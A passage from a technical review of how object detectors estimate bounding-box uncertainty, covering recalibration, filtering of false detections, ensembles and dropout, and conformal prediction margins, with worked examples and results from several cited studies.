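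Ordinary training on tokens has a related weakness, because it penalises a prediction in a neighbouring bin as much as one in a distant bin. Zhu and colleagues add a second stage of training that rewards overlap with the annotated box and accuracy at several scales, with a bonus for reaching a strict IoU. The reward therefore depends on how far off the box is, and the bonus sets a tolerance. *SATGround* (2025), a model for satellite images, outputs a special token instead of writing coordinates as text. The token passes the task to a small regression network, which returns five numbers for each box. This makes the coordinates continuous again, but the regression network needs a variance output or one of the other methods above to express uncertainty.

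A robot's maker may have no access to a vision-language model's weights or internal values. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, argue that uncertainty taken from the model itself is suspect anyway, because it comes from the same parameters as the prediction and inherits their bias. They use a separate Bayesian model, which estimates the uncertainty of each request from similar examples in a calibration set kept apart for this purpose. They report better calibration and better task performance with several vision-language models. Such a method could in principle reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share, if the calibration set contains similar cases and its annotations do not repeat the error.

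## Do these uncertainty scores pick out the bad boxes?

A good uncertainty estimate should be both calibrated and discriminative, and it can be either one without the other. It is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the true coordinate 90% of the time. It is discriminative if it gives bad boxes higher scores than good ones.

Suppose half of a detector's edges are clear, with errors of σ = 2 pixels, and the other half are blurred, with errors of σ = 8 pixels. One monitor gives every edge the same interval, 10.3 pixels to either side. This interval contains the true position for practically all of the clear edges and 80% of the blurred ones, or 90% overall, so the monitor is calibrated, but its scores don't separate risky edges from safe ones. Another monitor predicts σ = 1 for the clear edges and σ = 4 for the blurred ones. Its 90%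 intervals contain the true position only 59% of the time, but it ranks every blurred edge as more uncertain than every clear one.

The uncertainty scores need to be calibrated if an engineer uses σ to calculate the probability that an error exceeds a tolerance, then compares that probability with a percentage. They only need to discriminate between good and bad boxes if the engineer sets the alarm threshold δ by sorting annotated examples.

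### Correcting the probabilities

Engineers can often repair poor calibration after training, using annotated images that the detector was not trained on. A common tool is isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls. Suppose four equally large groups of boxes have scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and average errors of 3, 7, 5 and 12 pixels. The error should rise with the score, but it falls from 7 to 5 between the second and third groups. Isotonic regression replaces both values with their average, so the corrected scores are 3, 6, 6 and 12.

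Phan, Salay and colleagues (2018) were early to apply recalibration to boxes, in *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task*. They trained a network to draw one box around the face of a cat or dog, and estimated the uncertainty of each coordinate with Monte Carlo dropout and a variance output. For the right edge, the intervals that should have contained 40% of the true positions contained about 20%, while those that should have contained 60% contained about 80%. Multiplying σ by a constant could not fix both errors, because the 40% intervals were too narrow and the 60% intervals were too wide.

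Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon's recalibration method for regression normally uses isotonic regression. The version adapted for boxes uses a separate function for each coordinate to convert the model's predicted probability that the true position lies below a given point into the frequency observed on calibration images. The mean squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 0.027 to 0.00027, so the typical gap fell from 16 percentage points to 1.6. Each picture had one annotated face, so there was no need to decide which boxes belonged together.

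Phan and colleagues also recommend plotting the predicted variances against the squared errors before recalibrating. If large variances do not go with large errors, recalibration will not give useful estimates.

### When recalibration changes the ranking

Applying one increasing function to every score cannot put a low score above a high one. The method for correcting probabilities also cannot reverse the order if all edges share one correction and have Gaussian predictions. The corrected 90% interval for each edge is then c × σ wide, with the same c for every edge, so an edge with a larger σ still has a wider interval. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for the scores of 4 and 6 above, but it cannot reverse the order. Recalibrating in this way may therefore make a monitor's percentages accurate without helping it find more bad boxes.

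Correcting σ separately for each class can change which boxes rank as most uncertain. Suppose a car's edge has σ = 5 and a pedestrian's has σ = 4. If calibration images show that errors on cars are half as large as predicted and errors on pedestrians are 1.5 times as large, the corrected values are 2.5 and 6, so the pedestrian's edge is now the more uncertain of the two.

Correcting each coordinate separately can also change how the boxes rank if the monitor averages the coordinates into one score per box. For example, a box with σ = 2 horizontally and 6 vertically averages 4, and one with 5 and 2 averages 3.5. Doubling the horizontal values and halving the vertical ones changes the averages to 3.5 and 5.5, which reverses the ranking.

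### A confidence that includes position

A detector's confidence usually applies only to the label. In 2023, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania proposed in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* that it should also reflect the box's position. Their measure, the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LAECE), compares the confidence with the precision (the share of detections that are correct) multiplied by the average IoU of the correct detections.

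For each class, they sort the detections into 25 bins by confidence and calculate

LAECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |p̄ⱼ − precisionⱼ × mean IoUⱼ|,

where nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j, n is the total and p̄ⱼ is the average confidence in the bin. They then average the result over the classes. Suppose a bin holds 100 detections with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 90 are correct with an average IoU of 0.8. An ordinary calibration measure would find no error, because the precision is also 0.9. The product, however, is 0.72, so the bin has an error of 0.18.

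Oksuz and colleagues recalibrated detectors by fitting a function for each class that predicts the IoU from the confidence, with false detections counted as zero. On a large test set of everyday objects, linear regression reduced the LAECE of Faster R-CNN from 43.3% to 17.7%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 16.9%. ATSS, a detector that already multiplies its class confidence by an estimate of box quality, started at 15.7% and got slightly worse. A separate measure of detection errors stayed at 74.7% for Faster R-CNN throughout, since recalibration did not move any box.

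A low LAECE does not show that a monitor can find bad boxes. If precision times average IoU is 0.6 for a class, a detector that gives every box of that class a confidence of 0.6 has an LAECE of zero but cannot rank the boxes. Oksuz and colleagues also showed that they could lower the LAECE just by adding tiny dummy boxes with zero confidence, which count as perfectly calibrated because they are always wrong. They therefore remove low-confidence detections before measuring it.

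### How many errors a score can remove

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested discrimination directly, using the budget method described earlier. They trained EfficientDet-D0, a small detector from 2020, on two sets of driving scenes, KITTI and the more varied BDD100K. They also tested the BDD100K version on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They counted a detection as false if it had the wrong class or an IoU below τ, and averaged the results over six values of τ from 0.5 to 0.75.

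They compared three kinds of score:

- the entropy of the class confidences, which is high when the network spreads its confidence over several classes
- the aleatoric uncertainty of the box, from a variance output
- the epistemic uncertainty of the box, from ten dropout passes

They recalibrated the box uncertainties with isotonic regression for each class and coordinate, divided them by the box's width or height, and averaged them over the four coordinates. They then used an optimiser to set the weights for summing the scores. The table shows the share of false detections that the weighted sum removed while keeping 95% of the correct ones. A random score would remove 5% of the false detections.

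| Dataset | All three scores | Without dropout | Weight of epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72% | 71% | 0.03 |
| BDD100K | 38% | 38% | 0.00 |
| CODA | 46% | 44% | 0.00 |

Before recalibration and division by box size, the individual scores removed at most 15% of false detections on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K, so much of the success comes from this processing. These percentages include all false detections, even well-placed boxes with the wrong label, so they do not measure what share of badly placed boxes the monitor caught.

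The reported results may also be somewhat optimistic. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues chose the threshold using annotated validation images and evaluated it on the same images, so the monitor keeps 95% of the correct boxes by construction. It might keep more or fewer on new images.

### Why box size matters

Dividing the uncertainty by box size helped more than any other processing step. A car 400 pixels wide might have a horizontal uncertainty of 8 pixels, and a pedestrian 20 pixels wide an uncertainty of 4. Ranking by pixels would make the car more suspect, but its uncertainty is only 2% of its width, compared with 20% for the pedestrian. If each box can only shift sideways, with a Gaussian error, the pedestrian's box has a 38% chance of falling below an IoU of 0.7, while the car's has practically none.

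Part of this improvement comes from using an IoU tolerance, which is stricter for small objects. With a tolerance in pixels, the car would be the riskier of the two. With a fixed limit in metres on the error in estimated distance, the allowed pixel error shrinks faster than the object does as it moves away, so dividing the score by object size would not correct enough. A monitor should scale its score to match the tolerance it enforces.

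### The price of keeping more good boxes

When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues raised the share of correct boxes the monitor had to keep from 95% to 98%, it caught about half as many false detections. Many of the bad boxes it had caught at the 95% setting had uncertainty scores in the same range as those of good boxes.

On BDD100K there were about 31 false detections for every 100 correct ones, or about 310 for every 1,000. Keeping 95% of those 1,000 correct boxes loses 50 of them and removes about 118 false ones. Keeping 98% loses only 20 correct boxes but removes only about 59 false ones.

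On KITTI there were only two false detections for every 100 correct ones. By the same calculation, removing about 14 bad boxes means losing 50 good ones, even though the monitor catches a much larger share of the errors. Removing detections can never increase recall, the share of objects that the detector finds. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to work out when the gain in precision makes up for the loss in recall. For the individual scores with a 95% budget, this happened on KITTI only once τ reached 0.8, which is strict enough that many more boxes count as false. On BDD100K, it already happened below τ = 0.5.

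The right threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_F be the cost of keeping a false detection and C_M the cost of losing a correct one. If a box has a probability p of being false, keeping it costs p × C_F on average and removing it costs (1 − p) × C_M. The monitor should therefore remove it when

p > C_M / (C_M + C_F).

If losing a correct box is four times as bad as keeping a false one, a box should be removed only when the probability that it is false exceeds 80%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues consider the harm of each error too hard to define, so they limit how many correct boxes may be lost instead, which needs only a ranking of the boxes. They also allow the reverse, such as removing at least 95% of false boxes however many correct ones are lost.

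Whether these results justify a monitor depends on how harmful it is to keep a false box compared with losing a correct one. On KITTI, the monitor loses 50 correct boxes to remove 14 false ones, which is worthwhile only if keeping a false box is at least 3.5 times as harmful as losing a correct one. On BDD100K, the monitor is worthwhile even if keeping a false box is only half as harmful as losing a correct one.

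They count the removal of a false detection as harmless. That is reasonable for a box drawn on empty road, but a box with an IoU of 0.45 may contain most of a pedestrian, and deleting it leaves the vehicle with no detection of that person. For localisation failures, it may be safer to keep the box and treat its position as uncertain.

### Does dropout add anything?

The dropout passes increased the average time per image from 35 to 190 milliseconds and hardly improved the results in the table. The detector with only a variance output took 32 milliseconds. BayesOD had also separated correct from false detections slightly better without dropout.

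Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest that most false detections came from noisy images rather than a lack of training images. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives this some support by citing a 2023 finding that predicted variance rises with common causes of error, including hidden objects, distance and poor image quality.

Another explanation is that dropout measured epistemic uncertainty badly. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also scored the variances with the negative log-likelihood, which is high when errors are much larger than predicted. The dropout and learned variances scored 3.1 and 3.2 on KITTI, 26.9 and 3.7 on BDD100K, and 44.3 and 4.3 on CODA. The dropout variances were therefore much less realistic on the two harder datasets. The researchers did not test deep ensembles, so their results do not rule out epistemic uncertainty as a useful signal.

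An older study is more favourable to dropout. Catak, Yue and Ali (2021) introduced PURE in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*. The method runs a detector 20 times with dropout, groups the boxes by their centres and measures the area over which each corner moves. They tested three now dated detectors (YOLO, SSD300 and SSD512) on four sets of images, with nine dropout rates.

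The correlation between this area and IoU was negative in all 108 combinations, ranging from −0.13 to −0.78, so more movement went with worse boxes. The strongest correlations came from Stanford Cars, where each picture has only one annotated car. On KITTI, none was stronger than −0.44, which means movement accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in IoU. Catak and colleagues describe all the correlations as statistically significant at the 5% level, but two in their table narrowly miss it.

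PURE also averages the area over all objects in an image. A correlation with that average can show that a scene is difficult, but not which boxes are wrong.

### Ensembles in current detectors

The strongest recent result for ensembles comes from *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026), which uses a DETR-type detector. Such a detector starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, each of which can produce one box. One training method uses several groups of queries and discards all but one group after training. GroupEnsemble keeps five groups and runs them through the same network at the same time, so each group produces its own list of boxes.

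The table compares the methods on city streets in clear weather and in simulated fog. Probabilistic detection quality (PDQ) rewards correct detections whose uncertainty about both label and position is realistic, and higher is better. Confidence error is the average gap between confidence and precision. The times are for the decoder, the part of the network that turns queries into boxes.

| Method | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog | Confidence error, clear | Confidence error, fog | Time |
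|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.8% | 17.1% | 10.7 ms |
| Dropout | 18.9 | 17.7 | 10.9% | 14.6% | 18.4 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 19.3 | 17.5 | 9.8% | 12.1% | 53.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 17.2 | 10.4% | 14.4% | 18.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 19.1 | 10.4% | 14.0% | 18.4 ms |

The ensemble had the best-calibrated confidences, and its advantage over the ordinary detector was larger in fog. All the methods that compare several predictions roughly doubled the ordinary detector's PDQ, but that detector gave no estimate of box uncertainty, which PDQ penalises heavily. Yang and colleagues did not include a detector with a variance output, an alternative that needs little computation and did well in the EfficientDet study.

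Some of GroupEnsemble's improvement came from lowering the confidence when its groups disagreed about whether an object exists. If only two of five groups find an object, the method multiplies the highest confidence among them by two fifths. Without this step, the PDQ in clear weather fell from 18.8 to 15.9, and the confidence error rose from 10.4% to 13.4%.

The ensemble's members shared one encoder, the part that processes the image first, so they differed less than five separate detectors would. Zhang and colleagues mention that engineers also vary the training settings to make members differ more. An ensemble of fully separate detectors might therefore have done better, but it would have needed more compute. The study did not measure whether boxes with more disagreement were more often wrong.

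A second comparison from 2026, *Query2Uncertainty* by Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite result. It tested a camera detector and a lidar detector that output three-dimensional boxes, and measured calibration by the miscalibration area, the average gap between stated and observed coverage over all levels from 0% to 100%. This area is zero for perfectly calibrated intervals and 50% for intervals that never contain the truth.

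| Uncertainty of the object's centre | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, six passes | 35.9% | 31.6% |
| Ensemble of six | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Learned variance | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Learned variance, corrected for each class | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Distance to the object only, fitted for each class | 2.4% | 4.7% |

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the poor results of dropout and ensembles to the grouping step, which often merged neighbouring objects in scenes with many traffic cones and barriers close together. They tried other grouping methods and more dropout passes or ensemble members, but the results did not improve.

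The comparison may also have put ensembles at a disadvantage. Beemelmanns and colleagues report calculating the uncertainty from the spread of the grouped boxes, whereas the usual ensemble formula also adds the average of the members' predicted variances. A spread that is consistently too small or too large can still rank boxes well, so the poor calibration they found does not imply poor discrimination.

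The last row of the table gives another reason for caution about calibration. The variance there depends only on the object's class and distance, yet for the camera detector it was better calibrated than the uncorrected learned variance. It would give two cars at the same distance the same score, even if one was in plain sight and the other was half hidden.

Finally, the miscalibration area covers only boxes matched to a real object, and a match requires the two centres to be within 2 metres of each other. The measure therefore leaves out some of the worst localisation failures, such as a box 3 metres from its object.

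### Fog, new cities and manipulated images

Recalibration assumes that the detector will make the same kinds of error in operation as on the calibration images. If conditions change, a detector can place a box badly and still predict a small variance. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this by artificially degrading sensor data and by moving a detector to a new city. The table shows the camera detector's miscalibration area for the centre position.

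| Conditions | Learned variance | Corrected for each class | Corrected for class and familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Degraded images | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 10.1% | 8.6% | 8.4% |

The correction for each class removed about 60% of the calibration error under ordinary conditions, but only 26% on degraded images and 15% in Singapore. The distance-only estimate worsened more on degraded images, where its error rose from 2.4% to 7.4%.

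The last column shows Beemelmanns and colleagues' own method, which estimates how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in training. It can widen the predicted variance for unfamiliar objects, up to a fixed limit. The improvement was consistent but small. They describe the results in Singapore as robust, although the remaining error of 8.4% is more than five times the ordinary 1.5%. Part of that difference may come from training only on Boston scenes.

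Oksuz and colleagues found less damage to calibration. They corrected their detectors on one collection of images, tested them on another and then added blur, noise, fog and other effects. Faster R-CNN's detections became much worse, with its measure of detection errors rising from 74.9% to 84.4%, but its confidences remained about as realistic as before, with LAECE rising only from 17.3% to 18.1%. The detector could reject the most heavily degraded images without a penalty, which may have helped.

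They also tested how well the scores detect out-of-distribution images, which contain none of the objects the detector has learned. For a version of Faster R-CNN with a variance output, the area under the ROC curve was 94% for the class confidence and about 88% for the box variance. One likely reason is that the classifier also learns from very many background regions, whereas the box regressor learns only from candidates near real objects. This test does not measure how well the scores find misplaced boxes.

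CODA is the closest test of ranking under changed conditions. Filtering with the BDD100K detector's scores removed 46% of false detections on CODA, compared with 38% on BDD100K. But the optimised weights were different for CODA, which implies that they were refitted using annotated CODA images. A vehicle in an unusual scene would have no annotations for refitting its monitor.

None of these studies tested images deliberately altered to mislead the detector. The predicted variance comes from the same network as the box, so an attacker who can calculate which pixel changes move the box can also look for changes that keep the variance small. An ensemble makes this harder if its members respond differently to the altered image. However, alterations designed for one network often work on others trained on similar data, and if all members make the same error, they will not disagree.

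## Can a box be given a margin that is guaranteed to contain the object?

Recalibration makes a detector's probabilities more realistic but offers no guarantee for new images. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with almost any trained detector, does offer one. The engineer uses it to calculate how far to enlarge every box so that, for example, 90% of the enlarged boxes contain the whole object, without trying to determine whether a particular box is wrong.

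### From past errors to a margin

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to signals beside French railway lines. It used the simplest version, split conformal prediction, which needs a calibration set of annotated images that the detector was not trained on.

1. The engineer chooses α, the share of objects that may extend beyond their enlarged boxes.
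2. The detector processes the calibration images, and the engineer pairs each predicted box with a true one. The score is the largest shortfall on any side, meaning the furthest that the true box extends beyond the predicted one.
3. The engineer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In operation, the system moves all four sides of each new box outwards by that amount.

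Suppose a predicted box stops 5 pixels short of the object's left edge and 3 pixels short of its right edge, but extends 2 pixels past the top edge and 12 pixels past the bottom. Its score is 5, because a margin of 5 pixels would have been enough to contain the object. The errors at the top and bottom do not count, since they only make the box too large.

With 99 calibration boxes and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that score is 12 pixels, every new box grows by 12 pixels on each side. A box of 100 by 200 pixels becomes 124 by 224, or 1.39 times its original area. A box of 20 by 40 becomes 44 by 64, or 3.52 times its original area.

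The guarantee requires the calibration boxes and the new box to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change any probabilities. They are exchangeable if they are all random draws from the same source. The new box's score is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. The margin is wide enough if the score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%. For any n, if no two scores are equal, the coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

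This argument does not require Gaussian errors or even a good detector. A poor detector has larger scores, so its boxes get a wider margin.

Very small values of α still require a lot of data. The engineer needs at least 99 calibration boxes for α = 0.01, and about ten million boxes for an α of one in ten million. With fewer boxes, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so no finite margin has the guarantee.

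### Fixed, proportional and scaled margins

A fixed margin in pixels enlarges small boxes far more, relative to their size, than large ones. To make the margin proportional to box size, the engineer can divide each shortfall by the predicted box's width or height before sorting. Alternatively, the engineer can divide each shortfall by the predicted standard deviation σ, taken from one of the uncertainty estimates described earlier, and then multiply the chosen score by each new box's σ. The table compares the three margins, using invented values for the chosen score.

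| Margin on each side | Area of a 100 × 200 box | Area of a 20 × 40 box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 12 pixels | 1.39 times | 3.52 times |
| Proportional: 10% of width or height | 1.44 times | 1.44 times |
| Scaled: 2σ, with σ = 5 for the large box and 2 for the small one | 1.32 times | 1.68 times |

All three have the same guarantee, so the choice affects only how much space the margins waste. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) found that a fixed margin is most efficient when all objects are similar in size, and that margins that adapt to each prediction are more suitable when sizes vary a lot.

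Scaling the interval by σ helps if σ distinguishes easy edges from hard ones. In the earlier example, clear edges had σ = 2 pixels and blurred ones had σ = 8, and a common interval contained only 80% of the blurred edges. An interval of 1.64σ is 3.3 pixels for clear edges and 13.2 for blurred ones, and contains 90% of each.

The guarantee does not require calibrated estimates. If the network predicts σ = 1 and σ = 4 instead, every scaled score doubles, the multiplier rises to 3.29, and the intervals stay the same. If σ is unrelated to the actual errors, the guarantee still holds, but the margins become wider than necessary.

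### One score or four

The largest-shortfall score gives all four sides the same margin, even if the detector makes most of its errors at the bottom edge. An engineer can instead calculate a separate margin for each side. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the total risk to at most 10% by allowing each side a risk of 2.5%. This works because the probability that at least one side fails is at most the sum of the four risks, whether or not the errors are related.

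Splitting α in this way makes the margins depend on more extreme errors. With 99 calibration boxes, the margin on each side is the score at rank 100 × 0.975, rounded up to 98, which is the second-largest error on that side. The split is also conservative, with coverage of about 90.4% if the four errors are independent and 97.5% if the same boxes fail on all four sides. Andéol and colleagues say the single maximum score performed better on railway signals.

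*Max-Rank* (2023) ranks the shortfalls on each side separately and records the highest of each box's four ranks. If the 90th smallest of these is 95, each side's margin is its own 95th smallest shortfall, instead of the 98th as under the Bonferroni correction. The margins can still differ from side to side, but they are narrower than Bonferroni margins when the same boxes tend to fail on several sides.

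Separate margins can also correct a consistent bias. *TriCCOT* (Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a detector designed to run on board satellites, with α set to 0.15. Each side of the box can move outwards or inwards. The system then cuts out the adjusted box and passes it to a classifier. Without the adjustment, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 76.5 to 69.1. The adjustment took 2.4 of the 35.5 milliseconds needed for each image. The paper did not test a simple fixed enlargement, so some or all of the improvement may come from showing the classifier more of the surroundings.

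### Runways that must fit inside the box

A box that contains the whole object is preferable in a landing system. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, consider a system that crops the image to the detected runway, finds the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The position becomes unreliable if the crop cuts off a corner, but if the crop is too large, the system locates the corners less precisely.

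They trained two small YOLO detectors on synthetic views and tested them on a mixture of real and synthetic images, each with one annotated runway. They set α to 0.3 for the whole box and divided it equally among the four sides. This is a lenient target, since it allows three runways in ten to extend beyond their boxes.

They also introduced conformal mean average precision (conformal mAP), which requires the box to contain the entire annotated runway as well as meet the usual minimum IoU of 0.5.

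| Detector and margin | Average margin per side | Runways contained | Ordinary mAP | Conformal mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, no margin | none | not reported | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 8.8 pixels | 77.1% | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 12.2 pixels | 75.9% | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, no margin | none | not reported | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 7.0 pixels | 75.7% | 95.1 | 55.8 |
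| YOLOv6, proportional | 9.9 pixels | 73.9% | 96.7 | 52.7 |

Even a good detector can score very low without a margin. If each edge of a tight box is equally likely to fall inside or outside the true edge, and the four errors are independent, only one box in 16 contains the whole object. When Zouzou and colleagues accepted boxes that contained a minimum share of the runway, and averaged the scores over minimums from 80% to 100%, the detectors scored 46.9 and 51.9 without a margin and about 81 to 82 with one.

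Conformal mAP can be lower than the percentage of runways contained, because a runway that extends beyond its box lowers both precision and recall. If 76% of the boxes contain their runway, and the confidence scores do not separate these boxes from the rest, the score is roughly 0.76 × 0.76, or 58 out of 100. This is close to the results in the table.

All four versions exceeded the 70% target, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to the cautious Bonferroni correction. The margins also varied by side. For YOLOv5 with fixed margins, they were 11.8 pixels on the left and 5.8 at the top, whereas a single maximum score would have given every side the same margin.

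Fixed margins reduced ordinary mAP more than proportional ones did, probably because they enlarge the boxes around distant runways too much. Some enlarged boxes fell below an IoU of 0.5 and counted as false positives even though they contained the whole runway.

### Confidence, position and class together

Complete containment is a strict requirement, because a box that cuts off one row of pixels fails just like a box that misses half the object. Conformal risk control relaxes it by limiting an average loss instead. The loss can be any measure from 0 to 1 that never increases as the margin widens. The engineer picks the smallest margin for which

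(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration image i, and the added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new image.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, the losses may add up to at most 9. Suppose each image contains one object. If the loss is 1 whenever the object extends beyond its box, at most nine objects may extend beyond their boxes, and the margin is the 90th smallest score, as before. If the loss is the share of the object's area left outside the box, nine objects may be missed completely, or 90 may each have a tenth of their area left outside. The boxes could therefore satisfy the guarantee while leaving out the feet of nearly every pedestrian, which would spoil distance estimates based on the bottom edge.

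*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina et al., 2025) extends this method to a complete detector. It sets the confidence threshold first, because no margin can cover an object if the detector has discarded every box in the image. It then calculates a margin for the boxes and, separately, a set of possible class labels for each box. If α is 0.05 for position and 0.05 for class, the combined risk is at most 0.1.

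They tested the method on COCO, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. In one version, the confidence threshold had to keep at least as many boxes as there were annotated objects in all but about 2% of images. With the detector DETR, this meant keeping 26 boxes per image on average. The rule only counts the boxes and does not check whether they are near the objects.

The measured losses stayed close to their limits in almost every test. The width of the margin depended strongly on what counted as a failure. Andéol and colleagues report the size of the enlarged boxes as a stretch, which is the square root of the ratio of new area to old. When the loss was the share of objects not fully contained, the best stretch was 1.58, or about 2.5 times the area. When it was the share of area left outside, the best stretch was 1.06, or about 12% more area.

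The choice of rule for pairing objects with boxes made an even larger difference. The table shows the best result for each rule at a combined risk of 0.1.

| How the test pairs objects with boxes | Stretch | Class labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the correct class | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| A mixture of these two | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Generalised IoU, an overlap measure that also handles separate boxes | 29.1 | 46.8 |

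Pairing by class alone can match a car with a box around another car on the far side of the image, and the margin must then be wide enough to reach from one to the other. Stretching a box by a factor of 15 multiplies its area by 225, so many boxes would fill the whole image. Pairing by position avoids this, but the nearest box may belong to an object of another class, so the system has to list dozens of possible labels. The mixture is the only rule in the table that keeps both the stretch and the number of labels moderate, though it still nearly doubles the area and leaves about nine labels per box.

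These figures are the best from hundreds of combinations of settings, many of which gave boxes or label sets too large to use. Choosing a combination after seeing the test results can make the boxes and label sets look smaller than they would be on new images. Some of COCO's annotated boxes enclose a whole group of animals, so a detector that correctly boxes a single animal appears to have a very large error, which widens the margin for every object.

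The guarantee also depends on how a test treats missed objects. Andéol and colleagues count an image that contains objects but has no predicted boxes as a complete failure, and their pairing rule can match a missed object with a distant box. In the railway study, the box-by-box guarantee covers only objects that the detector found with a sufficient IoU. Coverage in such a study could be 90% even if the detector missed half of all signals, because the calculation leaves out missed signals. Raising the minimum IoU would narrow the margin, but only by excluding the worst boxes. Neither guarantee limits the number of boxes drawn where there is no object.

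### Margins that follow the predicted uncertainty

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* tested whether scaling by the predicted uncertainty makes the intervals tighter. The study used EfficientDet-D0 with a variance output on KITTI, BDD100K and CODA. It randomly split each dataset's predictions 100 times, using 80% for calibration and 20% for testing.

The study sets α to 0.1 for each coordinate, which guarantees coverage of only 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 60%, for the whole box. A reader could mistake this for a 90% guarantee. The table also gives the average IoU between the true box and the enlarged one, which is higher when less of the enlarged box lies outside the true one.

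| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Scaled intervals fitted the objects better but contained slightly fewer of them, so part of the improvement may come from lower coverage. A measure that penalises both wide intervals and missed edges also improved by 8% to 18%, which suggests that scaling did help. Recalibrating σ beforehand changed the IoU by less than one percentage point, as expected if the conformal multiplier corrects most of the error in scale.

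The same study then used a separate margin for each class. Since the true class is unknown in operation, the system first produces a set of likely classes and then uses the widest margin of any class in the set. On KITTI, the sets contained 1.8 classes on average. The study did not include this step for the other two datasets, where less certain classification would have led to larger sets and wider margins.

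The combined guarantee multiplies the two coverage levels. For 99% coverage of the class and 90% of the box, it is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%. This assumes that the two successes are not negatively correlated, meaning that a correct class set does not make a contained box less likely. The study considers this reasonable because hidden, distant or blurred objects are harder both to classify and to locate, but it did not measure the correlation. Without the assumption, the coverage in this example is still at least 89%, because the chance of at least one error is at most 1% + 10%, or 11%.

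Higher coverage made the boxes looser. With a class set and α = 0.05 for each coordinate, the guaranteed box coverage on KITTI rose from 60% to 80%, and the measured coverage with scaled intervals rose from 76% to 88%. The IoU fell from 76.7% to 70.2% with scaled intervals and from 68.5% to 59.0% with fixed intervals.

### An average over many boxes

A 90% guarantee is an average over all boxes, so the chance that a particular box contains its object may be lower. Suppose 90% of the calibration boxes come from daytime images and 10% from night-time ones. A 12-pixel margin might contain 94% of the daytime objects but only 54% of those at night. The average is still 90%, so the guarantee holds, but it would mislead someone driving at night.

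Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each group they can identify in operation, such as day and night. Each group needs its own calibration data, and *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* cites a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class. Andéol and colleagues note in their work on sequential risk control that no method can extend the guarantee to every individual image without further assumptions.

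The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A set of 99 boxes that happens to contain few difficult objects will give a margin that is too narrow. For independent boxes with continuous scores, the true coverage of a margin has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when it is based on 99 boxes, and about 0.6 points when it is based on 2,500.

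A further choice is whether to average over objects or over images. If five pedestrians are in view and each has an independent 90% chance of being inside their enlarged box, all five are inside only 59% of the time. When the average is over images, missing one pedestrian in a crowd of 20 adds only 0.05 to the total loss, whereas missing the only pedestrian in an image adds 1.

### When conditions change

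Exchangeability fails if the images in operation differ systematically from those used for calibration. A margin calculated from summer images may be too narrow in snow, and the calculation would not show this. Successive video frames are also a problem because they are not independent. In the railway study, the researchers left at least five seconds between the detections they selected from each video to reduce this dependence.

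CODA does not test this failure, although *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* presents it as an example of changed conditions. The detector was trained on BDD100K, but the calibration and test boxes came from a random split of CODA, so they were exchangeable. The result shows that conformal prediction can work with a detector outside its training domain if annotated images from the new domain are available.

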